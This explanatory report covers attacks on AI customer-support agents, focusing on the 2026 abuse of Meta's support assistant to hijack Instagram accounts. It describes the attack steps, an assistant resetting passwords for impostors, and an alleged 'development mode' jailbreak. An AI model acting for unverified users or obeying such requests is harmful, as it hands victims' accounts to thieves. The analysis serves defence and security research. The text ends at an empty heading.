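# Social-engineering attacks on AI help desks, including modified apps and hidden characters

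## What is an AI help desk, and why do attackers target it?

An AI help desk is a customer-service channel in which a language model answers customers. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Many such help desks only answer questions, but an AI support agent can also act on the customer's account, for example by resetting the password, replacing the email address on file, or issuing a refund. On its product page *Customer support*, Meta contrasts its assistant with help centres that only point people to articles, and offers it for password resets at any hour. Meta (2026) announced the assistant's global release on Facebook and Instagram in March of that year.

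Attackers want those powers because companies send password-reset codes to the email address on an account, so whoever gets that address changed can often set a new password and lock the owner out. An attacker who convinces the agent that they own the account doesn't need a stolen password or a flaw in the database. Gaining access by deceiving whoever controls it is usually called social engineering. Attackers can deceive a language model in ways that would make no sense with a human clerk, such as using characters that the screen does not display. They may also alter the app that carries the message.

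### One request, from the chat window to the database

Suppose a customer opens the support chat and types "I have lost access to my email." She wants the company to put a new email address on her account. Designs vary by company, but her message usually takes the following path.

A help desk conversation starts in the client, the app or web page that sends the customer's messages to the company's server. The customer trusts that the chat window belongs to the company, but the company has much less reason to trust the client, which runs on a device outside its control. An attacker can alter the app or write a script that imitates it.

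The server receives the message. The company wrote the server's code and controls the machines that run it, so it can rely on whatever the server has checked for itself. If the customer is logged in, her client also sends a session token, a secret string that the server issued when she entered her password. The server uses the token to identify her account. A customer who is locked out has no token, so the server has a network address, perhaps some details of the device, and the account name she typed, which anyone could have typed.

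Next the server assembles the prompt, which is all the text the model will read. It begins with plain-language instructions from the operator, the company that deploys the model. These might tell the model to help with login trouble and to confirm ownership before changing contact details. Then come descriptions of the available actions, the conversation so far, sometimes records the server has fetched, and the customer's message. The operator relies on the model to give the operator's instructions priority over the rest of the prompt.

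The model generates text from the prompt. Some of this text is a reply to the customer, and some may be a tool call, which is a structured request that makes other software do something. In this case, the tool call would name the action, changing an email address, and supply the account and the new address. The model can't access the database directly, so ordinary software reads the tool call and carries it out. The developers of that software have often assumed that the model's request was justified.

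The account database comes last, and it accepts the change because the request arrives with the support system's credentials. Those credentials have to cover every customer's account so that the agent can help any customer. The request doesn't have to show who was typing in the chat window.

Along this path, the company has to authenticate the person asking and decide whether the request is authorised. Authentication establishes who is asking. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US standards agency NIST wrote for government systems, describes this as establishing that a claimant is a subscriber whom the system has authenticated before. Authorisation determines whether that person may have the action performed. For example, a customer can prove who she is and still have no right to a refund on a stranger's order. Changing the email address on an account is a privileged action,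 which an ordinary user cannot perform without proof of identity.

On a settings page, ordinary code checks for that proof. With a support agent, developers can build the same check into the server or the software that executes tool calls. They can also leave it to the operator's instructions, but then a sentence in the prompt is the only safeguard between the user and the database. If the model doesn't follow that sentence, the components after it still work as designed and carry out the model's request.

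### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why such a sentence can fail. It compares the problem with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers learned to prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which fix in advance what counts as the command, so the database engine never executes the rest. A language model has no such division. The operator's instructions and the customer's message are both just text from which it predicts the next token. Developers can label the customer's text as data and train the model to prioritise instructions, but David C thinks both measures only make failure rarer and doubts that anyone will find a complete cure.

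Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. It is direct if the attacker types it into the chat and indirect if the attacker plants it in material the model reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate. An AI support agent may read a lot of similar material, such as attachments, order notes, profile fields and earlier tickets.

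Many deceptions need no prompt injection. For example, an attacker might falsely claim to own an account and say that the old address has stopped working. The agent then applies the operator's rules to false facts. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would find none, because the attacker has given no instruction that conflicts with the operator's.

Either way, the agent uses the company's powers for someone who has no right to them, a failure decades older than language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translated users' code into a form the machine could run, in a system directory. The compiler collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory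 so that it could save these statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority. It had the permissions of the user who ran it and its own permission to write in the directory, but no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Such a program is called a confused deputy because it is led to use its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

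Hardy found the obvious fixes unsatisfactory. A compiler that rejected the billing file's name would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, while one that rejected the whole directory would block legitimate requests. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between their two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

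A careless support agent fails in the same way as Hardy's compiler, with an account name in place of the file name. The person in the chat names an account, and the agent changes it on the company's authority when it should have relied on the customer's. Hardy points out that the compiler's output routine was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler received its licence. Similarly, a chatbot that accepts false claims is a nuisance at first, but it becomes a security risk when a developer connects it to a tool that changes accounts.

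David C applies Hardy's term "confused deputy" to language models. He argues that designers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so they should limit what its tools can do. The software that executes the tool calls is ordinary code, though, and developers can repair it as they would any other program.

### Why account recovery is the weak point

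Hardy's remedy assumes that a user already holds some authority and can pass it on. That assumption fails in account recovery, the procedure for restoring access to someone who can no longer log in normally. The customer has nothing the system recognises, so the company has to decide whether to give her authority again.

NIST recognises four general ways of doing so:

- a recovery code that the customer saved in advance
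- a code that the company sends to a recovery address on file
- a code that goes to a trusted contact whom the customer named earlier
- a repeat of the identity check from when the account was opened

NIST allows an organisation to add its own method, such as dealing with a support agent, but only after a documented risk analysis.

A user who has lost access to her email cannot use most of the recovery methods on that list. She cannot read a code sent to the old address, and she may never have saved a recovery code or named a recovery contact. If she has neither, and the company did not check her identity when she signed up, it has no earlier check to repeat, and she could not recover the account under NIST's rules. A commercial platform not bound by those rules will probably want to help her anyway.

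The help desk then has only the customer's story to rely on. An honest customer writes that her old email address no longer works and gives a new one, but a thief can send the same message word for word. Sending a confirmation code to the new address proves only that the person typing can read that inbox. The company can't simply refuse all such requests either, because after a successful hijacking the address on file may belong to the thief, and the real owner must ask the company to override it.

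As a backstop, NIST requires every account recovery to trigger a notice to the addresses on file, with clear instructions for anyone who wants to dispute it. If the only address on file is the one that received the recovery code, a letter must also go out by post. These notices help the owner detect a theft, though perhaps only after the thief has gained access to the account. NIST also accepts that recovery will generally be less convenient than logging in and may involve long waits.

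Companies introduce AI support largely to remove that inconvenience, and honest customers may benefit considerably. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) credits AI with making recovery faster and simpler. It reports that the relative success rate of hacked account recovery rose by more than 30% that year in the US and Canada, and that new account hacks fell by more than 30% worldwide. These are Meta's own figures, and a relative increase does not show how many owners still fail to recover their accounts. A recovery rate also does not measure how many impostors get through, which is the number that matters for security.

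### The human precedent

Attackers targeted help desks long before any of them used a language model. Saxe (2021), in *Account Recovery (v3)*, a guide for people who manage digital identity, recommends a companion article on customer service because account recovery and customer service overlap. The best measurements of the problem come from mobile carriers. In a SIM swap, a carrier moves a customer's phone number to a new SIM card, the chip that ties a phone to its number. An attacker who gets a victim's number moved to their own SIM card receives the victim's calls and texts, including codes for two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

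In *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton (2020) tested how easily a stranger could get a SIM swap. They created ten identities and opened a prepaid account for each at five US carriers, 50 accounts in all. They used every phone for at least a week to build up a history. Between May and July 2019, research assistants called customer service, said the SIM seemed faulty, and asked to move the number to a new card. The simulated attacker knew only the victim's name and phone number. When the assistants could not answer a security question, they said they had forgotten the answer or gave a wrong one. They used no other persuasion.

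The carriers granted 39 of the 50 requests. The last three columns show what got the caller through in each successful call.

| Carrier | Swaps granted, of 10 | Recently dialled numbers | Last payment | No check passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| T-Mobile | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Verizon | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Tracfone | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| US Mobile | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

An attacker can create call records and payments, even though both seem like private knowledge. The attacker can trick the victim into calling a number the attacker knows, and several carriers accepted payments towards an account without asking who was paying. A caller needed only one correct answer to pass, even after failing every earlier question. Some representatives also gave hints. One at AT&T let the caller keep guessing a date and indicated whether the guesses were getting closer.

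The nine swaps without a correct answer are the most relevant to AI agents. Lee and colleagues inferred from them that the carriers' back-end systems did not enforce authentication before a change. Like the model in an AI help desk, the representative had instructions to check, but the system would act whether or not they did. Lee and colleagues recommended better training but added that this would not be enough without technical safeguards.

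The sample is small and covers only prepaid accounts, though the team also tried one postpaid account at each of three carriers. The data is also old, and T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call logs to authenticate customers. But real attackers know more than a name and a number, and they do use persuasion, so the researchers treated their success rate as a lower bound. They also found that a SIM swap alone was enough to take over an account on 17 of the more than 140 websites they examined.

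A lawsuit over a corporate help desk alleges the same weakness, at greater cost. In July 2025 the cleaning-products maker Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its internal service desk, over an August 2023 cyberattack. According to the complaint, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), the attacker called and asked for credentials, and "Cognizant handed the credentials right over."

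The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the alleged calls. A caller posing as an employee got the help desk to reset a password. When the caller said they couldn't reach the company's private network either, the agent reset that password too. In further calls that day, the desk reset the employee's second login factor more than once and changed the phone number that received the codes. The attacker then repeated the method with the account of an employee in IT security, which had privileged access. Since January 2023, Clorox's written rules had required staff to use a verification tool or, failing that, ask for the caller's username and manager's name, and to email the employee and the manager after any reset. Clorox alleges that the agent did none of this and puts its losses at $380 million.

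Cognizant denies responsibility. It told The Record that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk tasks, said it had performed them reasonably, and blamed Clorox's security for the damage. Atkins (2026) reported in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* that a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation in March 2026 but let most of the suit proceed.

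### What changes when software answers

At Tracfone and US Mobile, the outcome of a call seems to have depended on which representative answered. Some skipped the check, and others refused the request. An AI help desk typically uses the same model and instructions in every chat, so a weakness in either is present for every caller.

The replies still vary, because language models usually choose among likely continuations partly at random. A trick may therefore work only now and then, but an attacker can keep trying. If a trick works in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who opens 60 chats has about a 95% chance of at least one success. Opening that many chats takes very little effort or risk unless the company limits or watches for repeated failures, whereas 60 phone calls to a human help desk would take days and might well attract attention.

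Uniformity also helps the defender. A company that finds a fault can correct it for every conversation at once, while a phone centre has to retrain its staff and rely on them to follow the training. A check in the code that executes tool calls also applies every time, whereas Clorox alleges in its complaint that a human agent skipped every step despite written rules and weekly meetings with the contractor's managers.

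Krebs on Security (2026) quotes Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, who sees AI bots as just as eager to help as human staff and just as easy to trick. But a trick that fools one human clerk may not work on another, while a method that works on an AI support agent can be shared for strangers to repeat. At the end of May 2026, video instructions for getting Meta's assistant to reset Instagram passwords spread on Telegram.

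## How did attackers take over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant?

Meta had been introducing the assistant for about six months when those instructions reached Telegram. In December 2025, Meta described it as new technology that it was testing on Facebook and might bring to its other apps. In the same post, it announced changes to account recovery. Its systems had become better at recognising a person's usual devices and login locations, and a locked-out user could now record an optional selfie video as further proof of identity.

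Meta released the assistant more widely in March 2026. It said the assistant could reset passwords and change profile settings on Facebook, and would later do the same on Instagram. Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who needed help logging in to either service, starting with "select cases" in the US and Canada. Locked-out users have no session token, so they were the hardest for Meta to identify.

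Meta later dated the breach to 17 April in its entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The attack became widely known six weeks later, over the weekend of 30 and 31 May, when hijackers put pro-Iranian images and messages on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, as Krebs on Security reported. The White House account had not posted since 2017, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), and the beauty retailer Sephora may have lost its account in the same way. Attackers also targeted short usernames, which fetch high prices on underground markets. The group that released the Telegram video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars.

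On Monday 1 June, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* made the method widely known, and Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had resolved the issue. Meta's shares fell more than 5%, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), although investors were already uneasy about the company's AI spending.

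Meta declined to tell Reuters more, but on 5 June it wrote to state attorneys general. Its letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), bears a company lawyer's name and explains the fault in some detail. Most of the other evidence consists of attackers' videos, victims' posts and news reports that draw on both.

### What the attackers did

The attackers first hid their location with a VPN, which relays a user's traffic through another computer so that websites receive that computer's network address instead of the user's. They picked an address in or near the town where the account's owner lived. Then they asked Instagram to reset the account's password and chose to chat with the assistant. In the chat, they asked it to link the account to a new email address they controlled.

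Schneier on Security's *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot* (2026) quotes a news account of the remaining steps. The assistant sent a verification code to the new address, the attacker typed the code into the chat, and a password-reset button appeared. The attacker then set a new password, which replaced the owner's.

The request that 404 Media printed is a few polite sentences long, with no invented emergency and no attempt to override the assistant's instructions. There is some evidence for the method besides the hackers' claims. *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*, a Swedish summary by Dagens PS, reports that TechCrunch verified that the code had arrived in the attacker's inbox.

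Returning the code proved only that the attacker could read the inbox he had just named. A code sent to the address already on the account would have been much better evidence of ownership.

Reports differ on what the VPN was for. In the account that Schneier on Security quotes, the attacker used it to avoid triggering Instagram's automatic protections. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) suggests that Meta was verifying ownership by location, citing Meta's December remark about familiar places. That would be a far worse design, because everyone in a victim's town would pass the check. But the remark only establishes that Meta used location somewhere in its security systems, and Meta did not mention location in its letter to Nebraska, so it seems safer to assume that a familiar location only helped the attacker avoid the automatic protections.

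MacRumors, a blog that mainly covers Apple, also reported, without naming a source, that Instagram sometimes asked for a selfie and that attackers used AI to get past this check. This is possible, since Meta offered selfie videos as a recovery method, but fooling a face check is a different attack from supplying a new email address. Meta described only the email fault to the attorneys general.

### What the owners saw

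Some owners got their accounts back quickly. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, told Reuters that it took her five to ten minutes. Others told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human about their problem.

In *Tell HN*, a public warning on the technology forum Hacker News, the user parable (2026) reported receiving about 100 password-reset emails. Attackers had triggered Instagram's limit on reset requests, so parable could not request an email when needed. Parable regained access through Instagram's separate procedure for hacked accounts.

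Another person in the same thread reported that Instagram ended their sessions and changed their password without sending an email, text message or push notification. The user then recovered the account and lost it again several times. If this report is accurate, at least one takeover happened without the kind of notice to the owner that NIST requires of government systems. A third user got an email saying that someone had added a phone number to the account on the evening of 31 May, but was unsure whether this was related to the assistant.

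### How many accounts?

Meta told Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in the state. According to the Nebraska letter, Meta arrived at such figures by counting users who did not have 2FA, whose passwords were reset through the support tool, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. It found 37 in Nebraska and called that an upper bound, because some of them may have recovered their own accounts. SecurityWeek applies the same caveat to the 20,225 total, which is reasonable because Meta presumably counted the same way everywhere.

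Some coverage omitted the caveat. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) presents the full figure as accounts that attackers hijacked. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, says "at least" 20,225 people were notified, although Meta gave that number as a maximum. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), published on 10 June, gives a higher figure of 34,000. That figure doesn't match the Maine filing, which is the better evidence unless someone can trace the larger number to a document.

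The state figures give a rough idea of where the potentially affected users lived. Maine and Nebraska together have about 3.4 million residents and 67 such users, or about 20 per million. At that rate, the whole United States would have just under 7,000 of the 20,225 total. Either other states had considerably higher rates or most of these users lived abroad.

The total also suggests that famous accounts were a small part of the attacks. Meta's maximum was 20,225 resets from 17 April to 31 May, an average of about 450 a day, though they were probably spread unevenly and an unknown share were legitimate. But parable's warning mentioned just over 100 stolen high-value accounts, so even if Meta's maximum is several times too high, most victims were people who were never named in the news.

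Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had viewed. They could have seen email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth, private messages and details of linked accounts.

### Did two-factor authentication stop the attack?

Meta wrote in its letter that someone who had reset a password could log in if the owner had not enabled 2FA. The attackers who released the Telegram video said their method failed on every account with 2FA. Krebs on Security concluded that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack.

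Engadget, citing security researchers, reported that hackers could easily take over accounts even if two-factor authentication (2FA) protected them. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that changing the email address let the hackers complete 2FA.

Tangermann's explanation probably confuses two codes. The code in the videos went to an email address before the password reset. According to Meta's December post, Instagram's 2FA uses a code from the owner's phone or from an authenticator app. An attacker with a newly linked email address could receive the emailed code and still lack the 2FA code.

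The owners' reports are harder to dismiss. Several people wrote on Hacker News that they had 2FA and that it made no difference. One said that attackers could turn it off without providing the second factor. Part of this may be a misunderstanding, because an attack can lock an owner out without letting the attacker in. Suppose Ana has 2FA turned on. An attacker resets her password and Instagram ends her sessions, but when he tries to log in, Instagram asks for the code on her phone. Ana is logged out and her password no longer works, so she naturally concludes that someone has taken her account.

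parable's case looks like this. parable had 2FA on and lost access, but the username never changed, and parable thought 2FA was the likely reason. An attacker who changed the username or posted something must have got further in. One Hacker News commenter did report having 2FA enabled and a username to restore afterwards, although nobody seems to have verified the story, and the comment doesn't make clear when the 2FA was turned on.

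Meta's total of 20,225 can't show whether attackers got past 2FA, because the company counted only accounts without it. If attackers did get past 2FA on some accounts, those accounts would be missing from the total, which would no longer be an upper bound on all takeovers.

Meta's account of the method in the videos seems more likely. People who advertise an attack have reason to exaggerate its reach, so their admission of a limit is some evidence for Meta's account, and it matches what a company lawyer told state officials. Attackers may still have used some other weakness in Instagram's recovery system to get around 2FA.

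### Who knew, and when did Meta close the hole?

Meta said in its letter that it discovered the flaw on 31 May. Engadget and MacRumors, citing 404 Media, reported that Telegram users had been discussing it since March. On Maine's form, Meta gave 17 April as the date the breach occurred. Help Net Security reads this as the possible date of the first unauthorised access, which would be more than six weeks before Meta discovered the flaw.

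These dates may all be right. Hackers could have traded the idea in March without using it much until April, or they may have been discussing an earlier trick, and the fault Meta describes entered the software only in April. Meta's letter doesn't include the date the faulty code went live. If the fault was there from the launch, Meta released a recovery tool without testing for the most obvious abuse of it, whereas a fault introduced in April would mean that a later change broke something that had worked.

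parable's warning, which went up while the flaw was still open, put its age at "at least a few days" and asked any Meta employees who were reading to switch the AI support feature off. Instagram seemed to be testing the feature on only some accounts, parable added, and owners could not opt out. The warning doesn't establish that Meta had heard about the flaw before 31 May. It does establish that people outside the company understood the method well enough to describe both the attack and a sensible emergency response before Meta had acted.

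According to the Nebraska letter, Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the exploitation. Other reports are broadly consistent with this. Krebs on Security relayed a security blog's report of an emergency patch over the weekend, and parable noted within hours of the warning that Meta had fixed the problem. In a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 404 Media reported on 1 June that people in Telegram channels were saying the method had stopped working within the previous 24 hours.

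However, on Tuesday 2 June more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the same Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Android Authority found many similar complaints under Wong's posts, including one from Esther Crawford, a director of product management at Meta, who said that hackers had taken her five-letter username.

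Some of these people may have been discovering thefts from the weekend. Others may have mistaken Meta's clean-up for an attack, since Stone said some users would receive password-reset notices or face security questions when they logged in. Attackers may also still have had a way in. Telegram users claimed Meta had only removed a support option from the app, and there are related claims that attackers continued by using modified apps or contacting Meta's server directly.

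### A gullible model or a missing check?

According to Meta, the support tool, which its letter calls High Touch Support, "worked properly and functioned as intended". Meta said the fault was in a separate part of the code. That code should have compared the address the user supplied with the address on the account and rejected the request if they differed. It failed to do this properly and sent a reset link to the attacker's address.

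Experts told Reuters that the incident was a case of prompt injection. Aidan Sinnott, a threat researcher at Sophos, used the same term in The Guardian, according to bzh.life's Ukrainian-language report *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta*. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift called it "a foundational architecture failure" and told Reuters that Meta had given the model privileged actions without matching access controls.

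Whether "prompt injection" is the right term depends on what Meta instructed the model to do, which Meta has not explained. If Meta forbade the model to use an unfamiliar address and an attacker's request led it to do so anyway, the request overrode Meta's instructions and the term fits. If Meta allowed any user to supply an address, the model followed its instructions and the term does not fit. Meta's phrase "functioned as intended" and the plain wording of the request in the videos both suggest the second possibility. The attackers lied about who they were, which makes this impersonation. A better comparison comes from Engin Kirda, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, who told Reuters that scammers used to target people and now target agents.

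One way to test the rival diagnoses is to change the model and the check separately and ask what the attacker would have got.

| | Server compares the address with the one on the account | Server makes no comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepts any plausible request | Attacker persuades the model, but the server rejects the stranger's address | Attacker gets the reset link, probably at the first attempt |
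| Model questions suspicious requests | Attacker fails, and some honest owners face extra questions | Attacker gets the link whenever the model makes a mistake |

A working server check stops the attacker from getting a reset link, even if he can manipulate the model into requesting one. When the model submits a request to send the link to his address, the server compares that address with the one on Ana's account, finds that they differ, and sends no link. Better wording doesn't help him because the server compares only the addresses.

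The table leaves out one way around such a check. In the videos, the attacker first asked the assistant to link a new address to the account. If the model could change the address on file without proof of ownership, the attacker could do that first and then request the reset. The two addresses would match, so even a correctly working check would allow the reset. The check on resets therefore works only if changes to the address on file are checked just as strictly.

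If the model is cautious but nothing else checks the request, the outcome depends on the model's judgement in every chat. It might well refuse a stranger who wants the Obama White House account moved to an unrelated address. With an ordinary account, the model has much less evidence to judge by, because an honest owner may word her request exactly as a thief would. The tool is of little use to her if the model refuses them both, but if it helps only people who sound convincing, attackers will learn how to do that.

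On this comparison, the missing check was the decisive fault, and making the model more suspicious would have been a poor substitute. That supports both Meta's account of the mechanism and Westnedge's criticism, because both describe a system that performed a privileged action without properly checking that the user was entitled to it. They disagree about whether the cause was an error in one piece of code or a bad design.

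Meta's promise to "fix the authentication check" implies that a check already existed, which suggests a programming error rather than a faulty design. Meta also has an interest in that reading, since an ordinary programming error reflects less badly on its plans for AI. But the tool let a person whom Meta could not identify enter the destination for a reset link, and it relied on a later comparison to catch a wrong one. When that comparison failed, nothing else in the process stopped the link. Setting up the process this way was a design decision, even if the tool then "functioned as intended".

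The letter also leaves it unclear whether the "separate code path" was really separate from the tool. Meta wrote that disabling the tool removed the vulnerable path from its live systems. If so, the two were closely connected, and it's hard to see how the tool could have worked properly when the code that completed its resets did not.

### One outsider's reconstruction

A Hacker News commenter who said they had done a lot of bug-bounty research on Meta (finding security flaws for a reward) guessed at how the fault might have arisen, but warned that the guess could be very inaccurate. It would explain how strangers got through even though a check existed.

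In this reconstruction, the model could make two relevant tool calls. One started the verification of an email address or phone number, either one already on the account or any other the user typed. Ordinary software sent the code, probably without passing it to the model. The model received an identifier for that verification attempt. The other tool call took the identifier, the code the user had typed and an account name, and produced a password-reset link.

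The second tool therefore had to confirm that the code was correct and that the verified address belonged to the account. The attacker had read the correct code in his own inbox, so only the second check could stop him. The commenter suspected that the software no longer performed this check properly on Instagram, but recalled once trying something similar on Facebook and getting an error.

The commenter also guessed why Instagram might have differed. Thieves who hijack an account often replace the owner's email address. To help the real owner, engineers might have made an exception to the rule that an address must currently be on the account, and allowed recently removed ones. If they wrote the exception too broadly, or called the wrong function, the software might have accepted any address that passed verification. A test using an address with no connection to the account would have exposed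 the error, and the commenter thought nobody had run one.

This explanation fits the videos well because it accounts for the assistant asking for a code and then offering a reset button. It fits Meta's letter less well, since the letter describes a reset link going to the stranger's email address and doesn't mention a verification code. The letter may be a simplified account of the same steps, or there may have been more than one way to complete a reset.

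Another commenter suggested instead that the tool may have been built for human support staff, who were supposed to confirm that a caller owned the account before using it, and that Meta gave it to a model without replacing that step. If so, Meta's system would have resembled those of the mobile carriers that Lee and colleagues tested, which seem to have relied on representatives to ask the security questions. This would also favour Westnedge's diagnosis, because the check would have been missing by design. Neither commenter claimed to have seen Meta's code.

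### What Meta repaired and what it promised

Besides disabling the tool, Meta cancelled every reset link that the faulty path had produced, so attackers could not use any they still held. It required authentication before anyone could enter a potentially affected account, and told the owners of those accounts to set new passwords. Before relaunching the tool, it promised to make sure that the tool would check email addresses against existing account information before starting any reset. It also began reviewing similar recovery procedures on its other platforms, which suggests that it could not yet rule out the same mistake there.

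Meta's entry on the Maine website lists 19 June as the date for notifying users and shows that the company offered them no identity-theft protection. Android Authority reported that Meta had paused only the recovery tool and was continuing its broader AI plans.

It is unclear whether Meta has brought the tool back. Dagens PS wrote in September that Meta was about to extend the function to more countries, but this is weak evidence of a relaunch because Meta had announced such an expansion in March, before the attack. The legal consequences are also unclear. ClassActionU, a website that recruits claimants, invited affected users to join a possible class action against Meta, which indicates that lawyers were looking for clients but not that anyone had sued. The letters to attorneys general are notices from Meta and contain no finding by a regulator.

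The promised check will also limit whom the tool can help. Users who have forgotten their password but can still read email at the account's address will pass, but they could have used an ordinary reset link. Anyone who has lost access to that address will fail unless Meta accepts other proof, such as an earlier address or a selfie video. Meta would need to check that proof too, and if the Hacker News commenter guessed correctly, the attackers got in through this kind of exception.

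## How strong is the evidence that modified apps and hidden characters were used?

The evidence is weak. In the first week of June 2026, while Meta was still securing accounts, people began describing newer ways to misuse its assistant. The most elaborate involved altered copies of the Instagram app and hidden characters, which the model receives but the screen doesn't show. This claim seems to come from one short update to a blog post, based on a screenshot.

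The CyberSec Guru's post *The Meta AI exploit* first appeared on 1 June. According to its second update, username sellers were running modified Instagram apps on BlueStacks and similar emulators, which let a PC run Android apps. They were supposedly using hidden characters and carefully worded prompts to make Meta's chatbot change usernames, including rare single-letter ones.

The blog hedged the claim with "allegedly" and "reportedly". It credited the screenshot to "X/Twitter" without naming the person who posted it. That person may have used the method, watched someone else use it, or copied a seller's advertisement.

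### A different result from the one Meta confirmed

Meta confirmed that strangers had reset passwords. A forced username change is a different kind of theft, because the thief would not need to log in. The owner would keep their photos and messages under a new username while the thief tried to claim the old one and sell it. Two-factor authentication protects only the login, so it might not prevent this.

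The faulty email check that Meta described to Nebraska's attorney general doesn't explain such a change, and Meta's letter doesn't mention usernames, altered apps or hidden characters. Still, the claim isn't absurd. Meta planned to let its assistant change profile settings on Instagram, and if those included usernames, the model may have had a tool for changing them.

The blog's one further piece of evidence is that bots monitoring valuable usernames had flagged several suspicious swaps. These bots can detect that a username has moved to another account, but not how. A thief who took over an account through a password reset and then changed the username in the settings would trigger the same alert. Thieves were stealing short usernames at the time, so some alerts were likely even if nobody had used a hidden character.

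A screenshot is also poor evidence for this method because it can't show hidden characters. A convincing demonstration would include the raw message, with the numeric code of every character, and a record of the account before and after. A researcher could produce both using accounts they own. Meta could check its logs for a tool call that changed a username without proof of ownership. Nobody appears to have published a reproduction, and Meta doesn't appear to have confirmed or denied the claim.

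### How the claim spread

Two later articles repeated the story without adding evidence. On 4 June, Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) credited The CyberSec Guru with reporting that another attack was circulating. It kept the emulator and the hidden characters but left out the username changes, so a reader could easily mistake the method for another way to reset passwords. Cork Safety Alerts' *Meta Patches Instagram AI Flaw That Let Hackers Take Over Accounts* then summarised the Malwarebytes article. All three reports depend on the same screenshot, but a reader who finds them all may think that three outlets have confirmed the attack.

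Other outlets used the blog for different parts of the story. Krebs on Security cited it for the emergency patch, and The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts* took several details from it. The blog described the basic email method much as other reports did, but some of its details are doubtful:

- It dates Meta's patch to Friday night. Meta told Nebraska that it discovered the flaw on 31 May, which was a Sunday.
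- It claims that the original attack bypassed 2FA entirely, which contradicts both Meta and the attackers who released the Telegram video.
- It presents as Meta's response a statement that there had been "no breach of our systems". Instagram had posted almost the same words on 11 January about an earlier problem with reset emails, as Black Enterprise's *Instagram Users* (2026) reported at the time.

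Meta may have reused its January wording, but the blog more likely attached an old statement to a new incident. The username claim could still be true, but this suggests that the blog was collecting material quickly and checking little of it. Two more updates describe other alleged Instagram flaws, again with images but no sign that the blog had tested the claims.

The sellers are a doubtful source too. A seller with a working method has reason to keep it secret, because Meta will try to fix any method it hears about. A seller whose method has stopped working can still profit from a rumour by selling instructions or taking payment for takeovers that never happen. SoylentNews' *The Newest Instagram "Exploit" is the Goofiest I've Seen* reproduces a developer's post that describes Telegram groups offering takeovers at steep prices. Such advertisements can be true, and the confirmed method also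 spread on Telegram, but that method was soon supported by a video, a verified code in an attacker's inbox and an admission from Meta.

### The supposed "development mode"

The CyberSec Guru's first update described a method that it called even worse than the original. Attackers allegedly went through Facebook's account recovery, asked Meta AI to turn on a "Development Mode", and attached an email address and proof that someone had compromised the account. The blog again credited its image to X and did not name anyone who had tried the method. It said it was waiting for more details but never added them.

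A chat in which the assistant agrees to enter a special mode would prove very little, because a language model may generate a plausible reply saying it has switched on a mode that doesn't exist. The model's ability to change an account depends on the tools the server gives it, and a user can't add a tool by naming a mode.

The phrase could still have had an effect if the model already had a powerful tool and only its instructions restricted the tool's use. Asking for a developer's mode might then have caused the model to ignore those instructions, which would be direct prompt injection. The remedy would be for the server to check the user's authority regardless of what mode the model has been told it is in.

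The attached "proof" is another possible explanation. The assistant may have mistaken a forged document for real evidence of a hijacking, and the talk of development mode may have contributed nothing. A tester could check this by sending the document without the phrase, and then the phrase without the document. Confirmation would require a matching change to a test account or Meta's record of the tool call, and the blog includes neither.

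### Did Meta remove only a button?

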